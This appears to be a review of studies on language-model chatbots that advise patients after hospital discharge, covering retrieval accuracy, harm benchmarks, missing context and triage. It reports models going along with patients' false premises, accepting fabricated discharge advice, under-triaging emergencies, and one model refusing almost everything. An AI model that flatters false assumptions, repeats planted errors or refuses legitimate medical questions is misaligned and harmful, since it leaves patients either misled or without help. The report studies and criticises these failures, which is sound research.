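Refusing to answer when the handouts contain nothing relevant is hard because the search in step 2 always returns the ten closest passages, even if none is relevant. If no handout covers knee pain, for example, the search may return a passage about wound pain. The check in step 5 should block sentences that the passage does not support, but a sentence can match the passage on wound pain and still be the wrong answer for a sore knee.

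The researchers tested AIVA on 750 simulated questions, made up of 250 originals and two paraphrases of each. Of the 750, 600 were about recovery, 120 were non-medical and 30 described emergencies. Three physicians graded the responses to the 250 originals and judged 246 (98.4%) correct. They considered the other four responses, which concerned physical activity, return to work, showering, and travel or driving, incomplete rather than dangerous. AIVA declined all the non-medical questions and flagged all the emergencies.

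The test questions covered the same 20 topics as the handouts, so the result mainly shows that AIVA can find an answer when the handouts contain one. The refusal test was also easy, because the researchers did not include medical questions that the handouts leave unanswered. An invented answer to one of those questions would do the most harm.

Even after the built-in checks, 4.4% of the content had no support in the retrieved passages, according to an automated comparison. The answers averaged between five and six sentences, so if 4.4% of sentences were unsupported and these were spread evenly, about a fifth of the answers would contain one. An unsupported sentence may still be true, but nobody at the hospital has approved it. The answers were written at an eleventh-grade reading level, so many patients would struggle with them.

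### How general chatbots do on recovery questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about their recovery use a general one that doesn't base its answers on approved handouts. Four studies published in 2026 tested such models.

- Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026), in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, used questions about orthopaedic surgery (operations on bones and joints). They compared two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with two that a hospital can run on its own computers, GPT-OSS and Apertus.
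- Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Lumbar fusion is an operation that joins bones in the lower back.
- Hu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about rehabilitation after surgery for a broken hip.
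- Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared ChatGPT 5.5 with DeepSeek V3, an older model, on recovery after childbirth.

| Study | Questions | Raters | Safety finding | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanter and colleagues | 20 | Two orthopaedic surgeons and two trainees | Harmful content in 9 of 20 Apertus answers, rare in the other models | Spine cases, for Apertus |
| Kara and Işık | 30 | Three neurosurgeons | One rater gave a low score to 2 of 90 answers | Showering and fluid from the wound |
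| Hu and colleagues | 42 | One orthopaedic nurse and two surgeons | 11 of 210 answers unsafe | Getting in and out of bed, amount of exercise, stiffness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 from guidelines, then 360 from patients | Three clinicians, plus the 120 patients for their own questions | Each model scored higher for safety on one of the two sets | Patients' own questions, for DeepSeek V3 |

Most of the answers were good. In the lumbar fusion study, all three chatbots averaged between 3.7 and 3.8 out of 4 for accuracy, and answers to general questions about medicines scored especially well.

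The failures tended to involve movement and wounds, much like AIVA's four misses. All five chatbots in the hip fracture study gave unsafe advice on getting in and out of bed. They told patients to move the good leg first, without adequate warnings about supervision or how much weight the other leg could bear. Some also recommended a fixed amount of thigh exercise without allowing for pain or frailty. In the lumbar fusion study, every chatbot scored lowest for safety on the questions about showering and wound fluid. These questions have reasonable general answers, but the right answer for a particular patient depends on the operation, the wound and the surgeon's instructions.

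A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers has to test the particular model it plans to use. Apertus and GPT-OSS both ran locally, but reviewers found fabrications in 11 of Apertus's 20 answers and harmful content in nine, while GPT-OSS had almost none of either. The reviewers did not always agree about what was harmful. On average, only two of the four flagged each of the nine Apertus answers.

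The childbirth study is the only one of the four that used questions exactly as patients might send them. The researchers first put 30 questions based on clinical guidelines to each model three times. Clinicians rated DeepSeek V3 safer, at 4.48 out of 5 against 4.24 for ChatGPT 5.5. Then 120 women who had recently given birth each contributed three related questions. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 4.90 for safety on these questions, and DeepSeek V3 scored 3.35. A hospital that chose the model with the higher safety score on the guideline questions would have picked the one that scored lower on the women's questions.

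The reversal is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The clinicians agreed poorly about the safety of answers to the guideline questions. All 120 women also gave DeepSeek V3 exactly 3 out of 5 for both satisfaction and usefulness, which seems unlikely because they were judging answers to different questions.

### What 20 to 42 questions can show

A short list of questions works well for finding faults that many chatbots share. One run of 42 questions was enough to reveal the bad advice about getting out of bed, which a developer could now correct.

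Short lists of questions are much worse at ruling out rare errors. In the lumbar fusion study, none of ChatGPT's 30 answers met the researchers' screening test for possible harm. But if one answer in ten were harmful, a set of 30 would still contain no harmful answers about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). So a clean result on 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. That upper limit is about 14% with 20 questions and about 7% with 42. Testing more chatbots on the same questions doesn't help much, because 210 answers to 42 questions still cover only 42 situations.

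The choice of questions also matters. Hu and colleagues dropped 14 of their 89 candidate questions because answering them required highly individual or specialist judgement. This makes grading fairer, since raters can agree on a correct answer, but it removes the kind of question that the heart failure patient asks on day six. Kara and Işık based their questions on surgeons' experience of what patients ask, checked against search data, rather than on questions collected from patients.

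In the three surgical studies, the researchers also told the models to include warning signs, which few patients would think to request. The results therefore show that the models can give warnings when asked, but not how often they do so for someone who types "can i shower yet". The researchers asked each model each surgical question only once, with no follow-up conversation in which the model could ask for a missing detail or the patient could misunderstand the reply.

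Some evidence suggests that language models make more errors on ordinary questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions were unsafe. It also cites research showing that standard medical benchmarks contain too few questions from patients.

### NOHARM and the problem of missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful measurement of harm, though it tests advice to doctors. It uses 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient, with details altered to protect patients' identities. The latest version, from July 2026, also includes ten variations of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice.

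For each case, the researchers listed many actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a medicine or arranging follow-up. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then scored each action from 1 to 9. A score of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 means that performing it could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the same extreme score. Otherwise, the researchers moved the error to a milder category.

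In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer has had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next dose more slowly, with extra medicines to prevent a reaction.

Across 20 language models and four commercial tools for clinicians, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which use retrieval-augmented generation to search medical sources, had the lowest rates. The researchers calculated that recommending nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system had only about a third fewer such cases, while the best had over 90% fewer.

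More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who reads only the answer would miss most of them, as with a rewritten discharge page.

The true share may be somewhat lower, because the language model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. That seems harsh for doctors, who can fill the gap, but more reasonable for patients, who may not realise that "monitor your symptoms" means "call the clinic today if this continues".

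NOHARM's cases only partly resemble patients' questions. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which patients at home also need. But the doctor asking the question supplies a history, test results and a medicine list in medical language, and can order a scan if the model recommends one. A patient may write one sentence and leave out the important fact. The cases also came from outpatient care and were mostly puzzling rather than urgent, so the percentages can't be used as error rates for aftercare advice.

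If anything, short, untidy questions are likely to be harder. Every model did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case, and a patient's account of her week contains many such details.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, who wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4 but often left out good recommendations it had given them. Clinicians who edit a tool's draft replies to patients could similarly remove a useful warning as well as an error, although the physicians in this study were writing their own plans, not editing a draft.

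### Asking about symptoms the patient has not mentioned

Earlier models were poor at asking questions. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions and work with incomplete information. Those models are now old, but checking on a patient still depends on asking questions well.

In *RECOVER*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed a check-in for people who have had surgery for cancers of the digestive system. The patient talks to a language model through a smart speaker. Clinicians helped the team choose 13 topics to cover each day, including breathing and persistent vomiting. If the patient reports being short of breath, the model asks whether it is constant or happens only during certain activities. Staff see a summary on a dashboard and can check the full conversation.

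Patients who say they feel fine may be the hardest for such a system to check on. The researchers simulated a patient with no notable discomfort and ran the conversation 100 times for each version of the system. With ordinary prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 56% of the topics, or about seven of the 13, before it stopped asking questions. When the researchers told the model to write out the status of every topic before choosing its next question, coverage rose to 94%, or about 12 topics. With the same change, a Claude model's coverage rose from 68% to 99%.

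This simple change had a larger effect than the difference between the two models. It also shows that a polite, natural conversation can be a bad check-in, because people usually stop asking once someone says that all is well. The heart failure patient might truthfully say so on the morning her scale shows three extra pounds.

After these design studies, 15 patients had one conversation a day with RECOVER for 15 days after surgery. Two people checked a random sample of 200 conversational turns and found no fabrications, misunderstandings or inappropriate medical assessments. Finding no errors in 200 turns is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5% per turn, though the real rate may be far lower. At 1.5%, a check-in with 13 questions would contain at least one error about 18% of the time.

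An earlier test with five patients suggested that people may tell a chatbot more than they would put in a questionnaire. One mentioned a fever and another low mood. But every patient tried the chatbot last, after imagining a call to the clinic and recalling a symptom questionnaire, so they had had time to remember more symptoms.

### What patients gained

*Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested MedEduChat, a chatbot that could read patients' medical records. Fifteen Mayo Clinic patients with prostate cancer used it for 20 to 30 minutes after their diagnosis. Their average score on a health confidence questionnaire rose from 9.9 to 13.9 out of 16.

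The study had no comparison group, so a conversation with a nurse or half an hour with a good leaflet might have done as much. The studies of discharge teaching also found that confidence is a poor substitute for understanding. These patients were mostly well educated, and they were learning about a new diagnosis rather than managing new tablets after a hospital stay.

Three clinicians graded 85 of MedEduChat's answers on a scale from 1 to 3. Correctness averaged 2.9 and safety 2.7, but personalisation only 2.3, even though the chatbot had access to each patient's record. The clinicians warned that records contain mistakes, confusing abbreviations and gaps, which a chatbot can pass on to the patient. When MedEduChat lacked an established answer, for example on whether to give up whole milk, it told the patient to ask a clinician. One patient said this eased the anxiety of waiting for answers.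 Others found some of the information frightening, especially when it mentioned death.

Chatbots may also help people take their medicines. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients*, pooled six randomised trials in people with long-term conditions. Adherence, meaning how closely patients took their medicines as prescribed, was 0.69 standard deviations higher with a chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.22), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Researchers use standard deviations, which measure how much patients vary, to combine trials that used different scales.

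The trials behind that average had very different results. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. In a trial from Pakistan, 83 of 220 patients in the chatbot group counted as adherent when researchers checked their remaining pills, compared with two of 219 in the other group. In the largest trial, with 4,640 patients in the United States, people had their medicine available on 63.0% of days with the chatbot and 60.6% without it.

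The large American trial included more than 80% of all the patients, but it has much less influence on the average than that share suggests, because the usual method of pooling gives large and small trials fairly similar weight when results vary this much. The more modest result is probably a better guide to what a simple reminder service can achieve. The Pakistani programme also gave patients access to doctors at any hour, so its results can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

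Chatbots that contacted patients daily, or weekly to monthly, improved adherence, while those that patients used on demand or that messaged only occasionally did not. This fits the idea that a system should contact the patient first, but each group contained only a few trials, which differed in many other ways. Chen and colleagues don't describe any of the chatbots as a language model, so the pooled result is weak evidence about current systems.

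Aftercare is also often more complicated than long-term treatment because the medicine list has just changed. If a chatbot works from the old list and reminds the heart failure patient to take her amlodipine every morning, improving her adherence would make things worse.

### Clinical outcomes are still missing

The studies of MedEduChat, RECOVER and childbirth recovery measured confidence, ease of use and the quality of the conversations, but not whether fewer patients had complications, returned to hospital or died. The earlier trial of automated texts in Pennsylvania did measure returns to hospital and found no benefit, though it used only simple scripted messages.

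A trial in Kochi, India, should provide more direct evidence. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to randomise 800 patients who have had coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Half will have daily check-ins with a chatbot for about 24 days after discharge, along with a wearable heart monitor and a nurse who responds to alerts. The main outcome is unplanned readmission within 30 days. The researchers expect to publish results in early 2028.

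The trial is large enough to detect a halving of readmissions, from 10.7% to about 5.4%. That target is very ambitious, at more than twice the drop that the much larger pharmacist trial was designed to detect, and the trial could easily fail to detect a smaller but worthwhile effect. If readmissions do fall, much of the drop may be due to the heart monitor or the nurse, because patients in the comparison group will have neither. The chatbot is built on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so by 2028 the result will apply to technology that is about five years old.

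## What can a language model not know about a patient, and what should it do about it?

Even a model that never made a medical error would give some patients the wrong advice, because the text it reads can lack a fact that the right advice depends on. Developers can help the system obtain such facts, or have it give advice that is safe even when they are missing.

### Five kinds of missing knowledge

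Some facts about a patient are not in any record. Only the patient knows whether she swallowed both of yesterday's water pills, and someone has to look at a wound to see that it is redder than it was on Tuesday. Patients often leave such facts out, as members of the public did in a trial by Bean and colleagues. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), the hospital doctor Jordan Dale describes patients whose AI tool had given them a different diagnosis, but who had not told it all the medicines they take. Patients may also not realise that their home life matters. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) includes a checklist of context that a health question may lack, such as transport, insurance and family support.

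Other facts are in a record that the system cannot open. ChatGPT's health feature reads only the hospital portals it supports and the data that other apps share with it, and OpenAI notes that access to a portal can expire, after which the user has to reconnect it. Some patients also withhold records on purpose. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, points out that patients cannot easily share a cholesterol result while withholding psychiatric notes from the same source, so a patient who wants privacy may have to leave out a whole hospital. If the system then finds no allergies, the patient may have none, or another hospital may have recorded them.

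A record can also be outdated or wrong. For example, a medicine list may still include amlodipine after the patient was told on the ward to stop taking it. She may spot this error if she remembers that conversation, but she is less likely to notice a wrong dose.

Some test results are still pending when the patient goes home. Most of the discharge summaries in Kripalani's review did not mention them, so a model given such a summary would have no sign that any results were outstanding. If the model has access to the patient's record, the result may appear there later, perhaps before any clinician has looked at it.

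The hardest gap to notice is reasoning that the clinicians never wrote down. A discharge summary may list "amlodipine stopped" without a reason. The doctors may have been worried about low blood pressure, or about ankle swelling, which amlodipine can cause and which can be mistaken for worsening heart failure in a patient who has that condition. If the patient asks why they stopped it, a model can easily give a plausible reason that was not theirs.

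### Should she take an extra water pill?

Suppose the heart failure patient asks this on the Saturday her scale shows a three-pound gain. She already takes her water pill twice a day. An extra pill might clear fluid before she becomes breathless. It might also strain her kidneys, flush out the potassium her heart needs for a steady rhythm, or lower her blood pressure enough to make her fall.

| What the answer depends on | Where a system could get it | How it changes the answer |
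|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Her discharge instructions, or the patient reading them out | If it allows an extra pill for this gain, she can follow it within its limits. If not, she should call first |
| Weight trend | The patient, her check-in replies or a connected scale | A steady rise before breakfast suggests fluid. A single reading after breakfast is less certain |
| Dose | The medicine list for what doctors prescribed, the patient for what she took | If she missed pills, the clinician may only need to get her back to the prescribed dose |
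| Kidney function | The chart or a connected record | If it has recently worsened, a clinician should decide |
| Potassium | The chart or a connected record | If it is low, an extra pill could make it dangerously low |
| Blood pressure | The patient, if she has a cuff | If it is low, or she is dizzy on standing, she should not take an extra pill before a clinician has assessed her |
| Symptoms | The patient | If she is breathless at rest or has chest pain, she needs emergency help |

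No system has all of this information. A rewriting tool is used before she leaves hospital, so it can supply only the plan and perhaps her weight at discharge. A hospital assistant has the plan if the hospital has given it her individual instructions. An automated check-in collects her weight and symptoms but has few facts from her chart. A reply-drafting tool can use her blood results, but her message may not be answered until Monday.

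A consumer chatbot connected to her record could have the most information, including readings from a smart scale. But its latest potassium result is probably from before she went home, and the higher dose may have changed her potassium since then. Her next blood test is days away, so on day three nobody knows her current level.

A language model cannot work out a patient's plan from general medical knowledge, because providers give heart failure patients different instructions for weight gain. Galileo's *Self-Adjusting Diuretic for Heart Failure* tells some patients to double their diuretic dose for two days after gaining more than three pounds in 24 hours or five in a week. Banner Health tells patients to see a doctor immediately if they gain more than five pounds in a week. UMass Memorial Health's *Heart Failure* asks patients to call after gaining more than two pounds in a day. An older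 article for clinicians, *Your patients can regulate their diuretics at home*, describes doctors who arrange in advance for patients to take an extra pill if they gain two pounds or more.

A patient who has gained six pounds in a week but feels well would double her pills under Galileo's plan and see a doctor immediately under Banner Health's. Both plans can be reasonable, since a doctor may trust one patient to adjust her own dose but not another. A model trained on many such plans cannot determine which one her doctor would choose.

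Her own discharge summary settles the question. It includes an instruction to call the same day after a gain of three pounds or more in 24 hours, and it does not mention extra pills. The safe answer is to keep to the prescribed dose, call the number on her papers today, and take no extra pill unless a clinician agrees. Breakfast may explain part of the gain, but waiting to weigh herself again on Sunday would risk a day's delay just to avoid one phone call.

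### When the discharge note is wrong

That answer relies on the discharge summary being right. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when it is wrong. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they took real discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. One told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. They also tested the models on health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. The basic prompt asked the models to look for incorrect or made-up medical information, so they had more warning than in ordinary use.

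Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the basic prompts with discharge notes, compared with about 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. Dennstädt and a commentary reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

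The researchers conclude that models are more likely to accept statements written in a formal clinical style. This is probably part of the explanation, because acceptance also rose when the prompt included a claim that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement. But the notes and the Reddit posts contained different false claims. Doctors had invented the false advice in the notes for the study, while the Reddit posts contained popular myths, which are likely to be easier to recognise because many websites have debunked them.

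The results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements across all three kinds of text, and some small models accepted over 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may well do better.

Developers often tell an aftercare system to follow the discharge note because this discourages fabrication, but it also makes the system repeat the note's errors. Mayo Clinic's AIVA, for example, checks every sentence of a draft against the passages it retrieved. If a system ran that check against a note that wrongly listed amlodipine as a drug to continue, it would approve the wrong advice and block a correct sentence telling the patient to stop.

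Letting the model overrule the note is risky too. A doctor may have left out a standard heart failure medicine because the patient's potassium was too high, and if nobody wrote down the reason, the omission looks like a mistake. A safer system compares the note with the medicine list and with general medical knowledge, tells the patient about any conflict that affects her, and asks a pharmacist or clinician to resolve it. These checks will miss an error that staff have copied into every document, unless the error is medically implausible.

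### What a system can do about a gap

A system that lacks a fact has several options, and a good answer often combines them.

- It can ask a question, such as whether her papers say what to do when her weight goes up. This works only if she can find the answer.
- It can answer conditionally. "If your plan allows an extra pill and you are not dizzy, follow the plan" is useful, but "if your potassium is normal" is not, because she cannot check.
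- It can name the record it used and the date. Austria proposes that every answer based on connected records should list the systems and dates searched and the categories the patient excluded. This would show her that the medicine list predates her hospital stay, though it would not correct the list.
- It can give only general information, for example on why heart failure causes weight gain. The risk is that she takes an explanation of how water pills remove fluid as permission to take another.
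- It can decline to answer, which avoids giving wrong advice but leaves her to decide alone.
- It can escalate, passing the question and the facts it has gathered to a clinician.

To choose between these, a system can ask whether any plausible missing fact would change what the patient should do, and how much harm the wrong action would cause. As a rough formula, it should find out more before advising her to act if

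*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the missing fact would reverse the advice, *H* is the harm from following the wrong advice, and *c* is the downside of finding out, including any delay and the chance that she gives up.

For illustration, let the nuisance of a phone call be 1. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that her potassium, kidneys or blood pressure make an extra pill dangerous, and that the harm would be 100 times as bad as a call. Then *p* × *H* is 5, more than the 1 for a call, so she should call before taking it. Skipping the call would make sense only if the chance of danger were below 1 in 100. If she asks whether to take her usual pill before or after breakfast, the possible harm might be only 2. With the same *p*, *p* × *H* is 0.1, so the system should simply answer.

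Nobody has measured these quantities for aftercare advice, and the formula assumes that the question or call will settle the matter. But rough estimates are often enough to show whether a question falls above or below the threshold.

The rule also means that the system needs to ask about only two of the table's seven rows before giving its main advice. It should ask about symptoms first. If she is breathless at rest, it should tell her to get emergency help, because nothing else in the table would change that advice and further questions would delay it. If she isn't, it should ask what is in her written plan, unless it already has the plan. Under her plan she should call, so her potassium and kidney results would not change the advice. The nurse who takes the call will want those results, and the system can help the patient gather the ones she has.

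### Do models ask for what they need?

Models are fairly good at noticing missing information but poor at judging how much is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026) removed facts from thousands of problems so that a model had to ask for them one at a time. In the logic puzzles, models said nothing was missing in only 0.6% of incomplete problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number helped only a little, because they still often chose the wrong facts.

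The study also included problems built from the decision trees in clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which question comes next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. In the logic puzzles, however, a poor first question did little damage if the second was good. These are tidy problems with exact answers, and a patient's replies are much vaguer.

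Asking good questions can help a model make fewer errors. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and then asks questions to tell them apart. On cases with missing information, it made about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than a model that answered at once.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, had less success with a simpler method. They gave three models 50 invented cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information, for a total of 200 situations. In each situation, the models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200. The Qwen model made a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after picking its own question and 38.1% of the time after receiving a random fact, a difference that chance could explain.

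Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask reduced wrong diagnoses from 32 to 30, but it also reduced correct ones from 105 to 78, so an "ask" option does not by itself make a system safer. This does not contradict the MedClarify result, because Yang and Wu allowed only one question and did not use a method designed to find the most informative one. Both studies were about diagnosis, so neither shows how well models would ask about a plan for water pills.

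Developers can rely less on the model's judgement. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) notes that models tend to accept what users say without questioning it and are hard to prompt into asking follow-up questions. It proposes a separate software tool that gives the model a question to ask when a customer mentions, for example, an allergy. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) puts another program between the patient and the chatbot to deal with missing context. RECOVER's list of check-in topics worked in a similar way. Clinicians could write such lists in advance for common aftercare questions.

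### Do models show when they are unsure?

When a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to its answers, about 90% of them are correct. Patients rarely see a percentage, so for them the practical test is whether the model's wording is more certain than it should be.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four language models on 50 health conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A good response would point out that something was missing, ask about it or qualify the advice. Language models from other companies graded the responses. By their grades, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if nothing were missing in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. All four scored between 92% and 96% on medical exam questions, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

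These rates may be too low. On a sample of 50 responses, the four grading models judged 66% to 84% appropriate, while two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% appropriate. However, 24 of the 33 different messages in that sample were cut off in the middle of a word, an obvious clue that information was missing, and 14 were still answerable after the deletions. Real omissions are probably harder to notice, because a patient who forgets to mention her kidney disease sends a message that looks complete.

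OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the version it gave to free users, became meaningfully better at asking for context and explaining uncertainty. Afrasyab's result for GPT-5.5 suggests there was still much to improve.

### Do models correct a false premise?

Sometimes what the patient tells the model is wrong. If the heart failure patient asks how many extra water pills to take to get rid of the fluid, she is assuming that her weight gain is fluid and that she is allowed to take extra pills. If the model answers with a number, its answer relies on both assumptions.

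*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. It tested five models on 100 of them. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of its responses, but 73% of its responses still went along with the false premise. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

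In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to be seen in person, because infections in diabetic feet can spread fast. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it. The researchers counted any such instructions as a failure, even when they came with a warning. This is strict but sensible, because someone who hopes to avoid the hospital may well follow the instructions and ignore the warning.

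Even when the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, GPT-5 went along with 60% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 with 33%. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly found that models do not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw. Developers train models to be helpful, which may teach them to answer the question as asked.

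These models are about a year old, but newer tests suggest that the problem remains. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models that work through a problem before answering. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge, and how often they failed depended on how strongly the user expressed the assumption. A patient who is sure that her doctor told her to double the dose may therefore be less likely to be corrected than one who is unsure.

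### When caution makes advice useless

A system that asks about everything and ends every answer with advice to see a doctor would also fail patients. Someone who asks about a water pill at ten at night and gets seven questions back may give up and guess. If the system gives the same warning after a question about soup and a question about chest pain, the patient can't tell from the warning which one needs a doctor.

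In Yang and Wu's results, Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where the file was already complete. Nobody had told it that the file was complete, and a clinician might also have wanted another test. But a system that can always ask another question needs a reason to stop. Under the decision rule, it should stop and give its advice if no likely reply would change that advice.

Checking every premise can also introduce errors. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that models answer ordinary questions worse when they check assumptions poorly. For example, a system might tell the heart failure patient that people with her condition normally take water pills once a day, when her doctors prescribed them twice a day. MedRedFlag cannot detect this kind of error, because all of its questions contain a false assumption.

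The grading scheme in *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), a paper on simulated patients, accepts an answer that gives a specific reason why the question cannot be settled yet, but not one that only defers in general terms. "Ask your doctor" would fail. An answer that would pass is "I can't tell whether an extra pill is safe, because your dose has just gone up and you haven't had the blood test yet. Call the heart clinic today." This answer also gives the patient something to tell the clinic.

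Some developers limit the number of questions. A prompt in *PROPER Agents* (2026) allows at most one clarifying question per response and tells the model to raise critical missing information itself if the message suggests urgency or possible harm. One question at a time is easier for a tired patient. But if the system asks nothing after that first question, the limit reinforces the tendency to stop too early that Huang and colleagues found. In the water pill case, the system could ask about the patient's breathing and never find out what her plan says.

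## Can language models recognise when a recovering patient needs urgent care?

Breathlessness at rest clearly requires emergency help, but most symptoms in the month after a hospital stay are harder to judge. A sore calf, a red wound or a dizzy spell may be normal recovery or the start of a complication. A language model has to advise how soon someone should see the patient, which clinicians call triage. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed.

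### Why urgency is hard to judge at home

People who have just left hospital expect to feel unwell. Someone who woke up with a swollen, painful leg would usually call a doctor, but a patient who had a knee replaced last week knows that some pain and swelling are normal. The same symptoms can have a harmless or a dangerous cause.

| Complaint | Often part of recovery | Possible complication | What helps to tell them apart |
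|---|---|---|---|
| Sore calf after a knee operation | Bruising and muscle ache | Blood clot in a deep vein | Whether the pain or swelling is new or growing, then an ultrasound scan |
| Redness around a wound | A narrow pink edge that fades | Infection | Whether the redness is spreading, and any pus or fever |
| Dizziness on a higher dose of water pill | A passing effect of the new dose | Too much fluid lost, disturbed blood salts, or bleeding | Blood pressure, a blood test, and any fainting or black stools |

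A model can't rule out a clot from a patient's description, because some clots cause few symptoms and surgery makes the leg swell anyway. It needs to recognise that the patient should have a scan soon. If she also has chest pain or sudden breathlessness, part of the clot may have travelled to her lungs, and she needs an ambulance.

The trend in a patient's symptoms often matters more than any one reading. Pain of 5 out of 10 on day six is reassuring if it was 8 on day three, and worrying if it was 2. A patient who opens a new chat on day six will probably mention only that day's pain. An automated check-in can also give the model her earlier answers, if it stores them.

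Medicines can also hide warning signs. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) lowers a fever, steroids can suppress fever and inflammation, and strong painkillers can dull the pain of a new problem. Many heart failure patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so they may be bleeding or seriously infected without the usual racing pulse. A system that checks for fever should therefore check when the patient last took paracetamol.

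### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) is the best-known test of a consumer chatbot's triage. It reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical fields, each in two versions, making 60 vignettes (short written cases). One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether a problem such as insurance or transport made care hard to reach. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses.

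The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency room now (D). Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring letters.

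According to their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the main tests from 9 to 11 January 2026, just after the product's launch, and the underlying model was gpt-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct letter.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
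| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble, but gave the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to treat the attack as an emergency.

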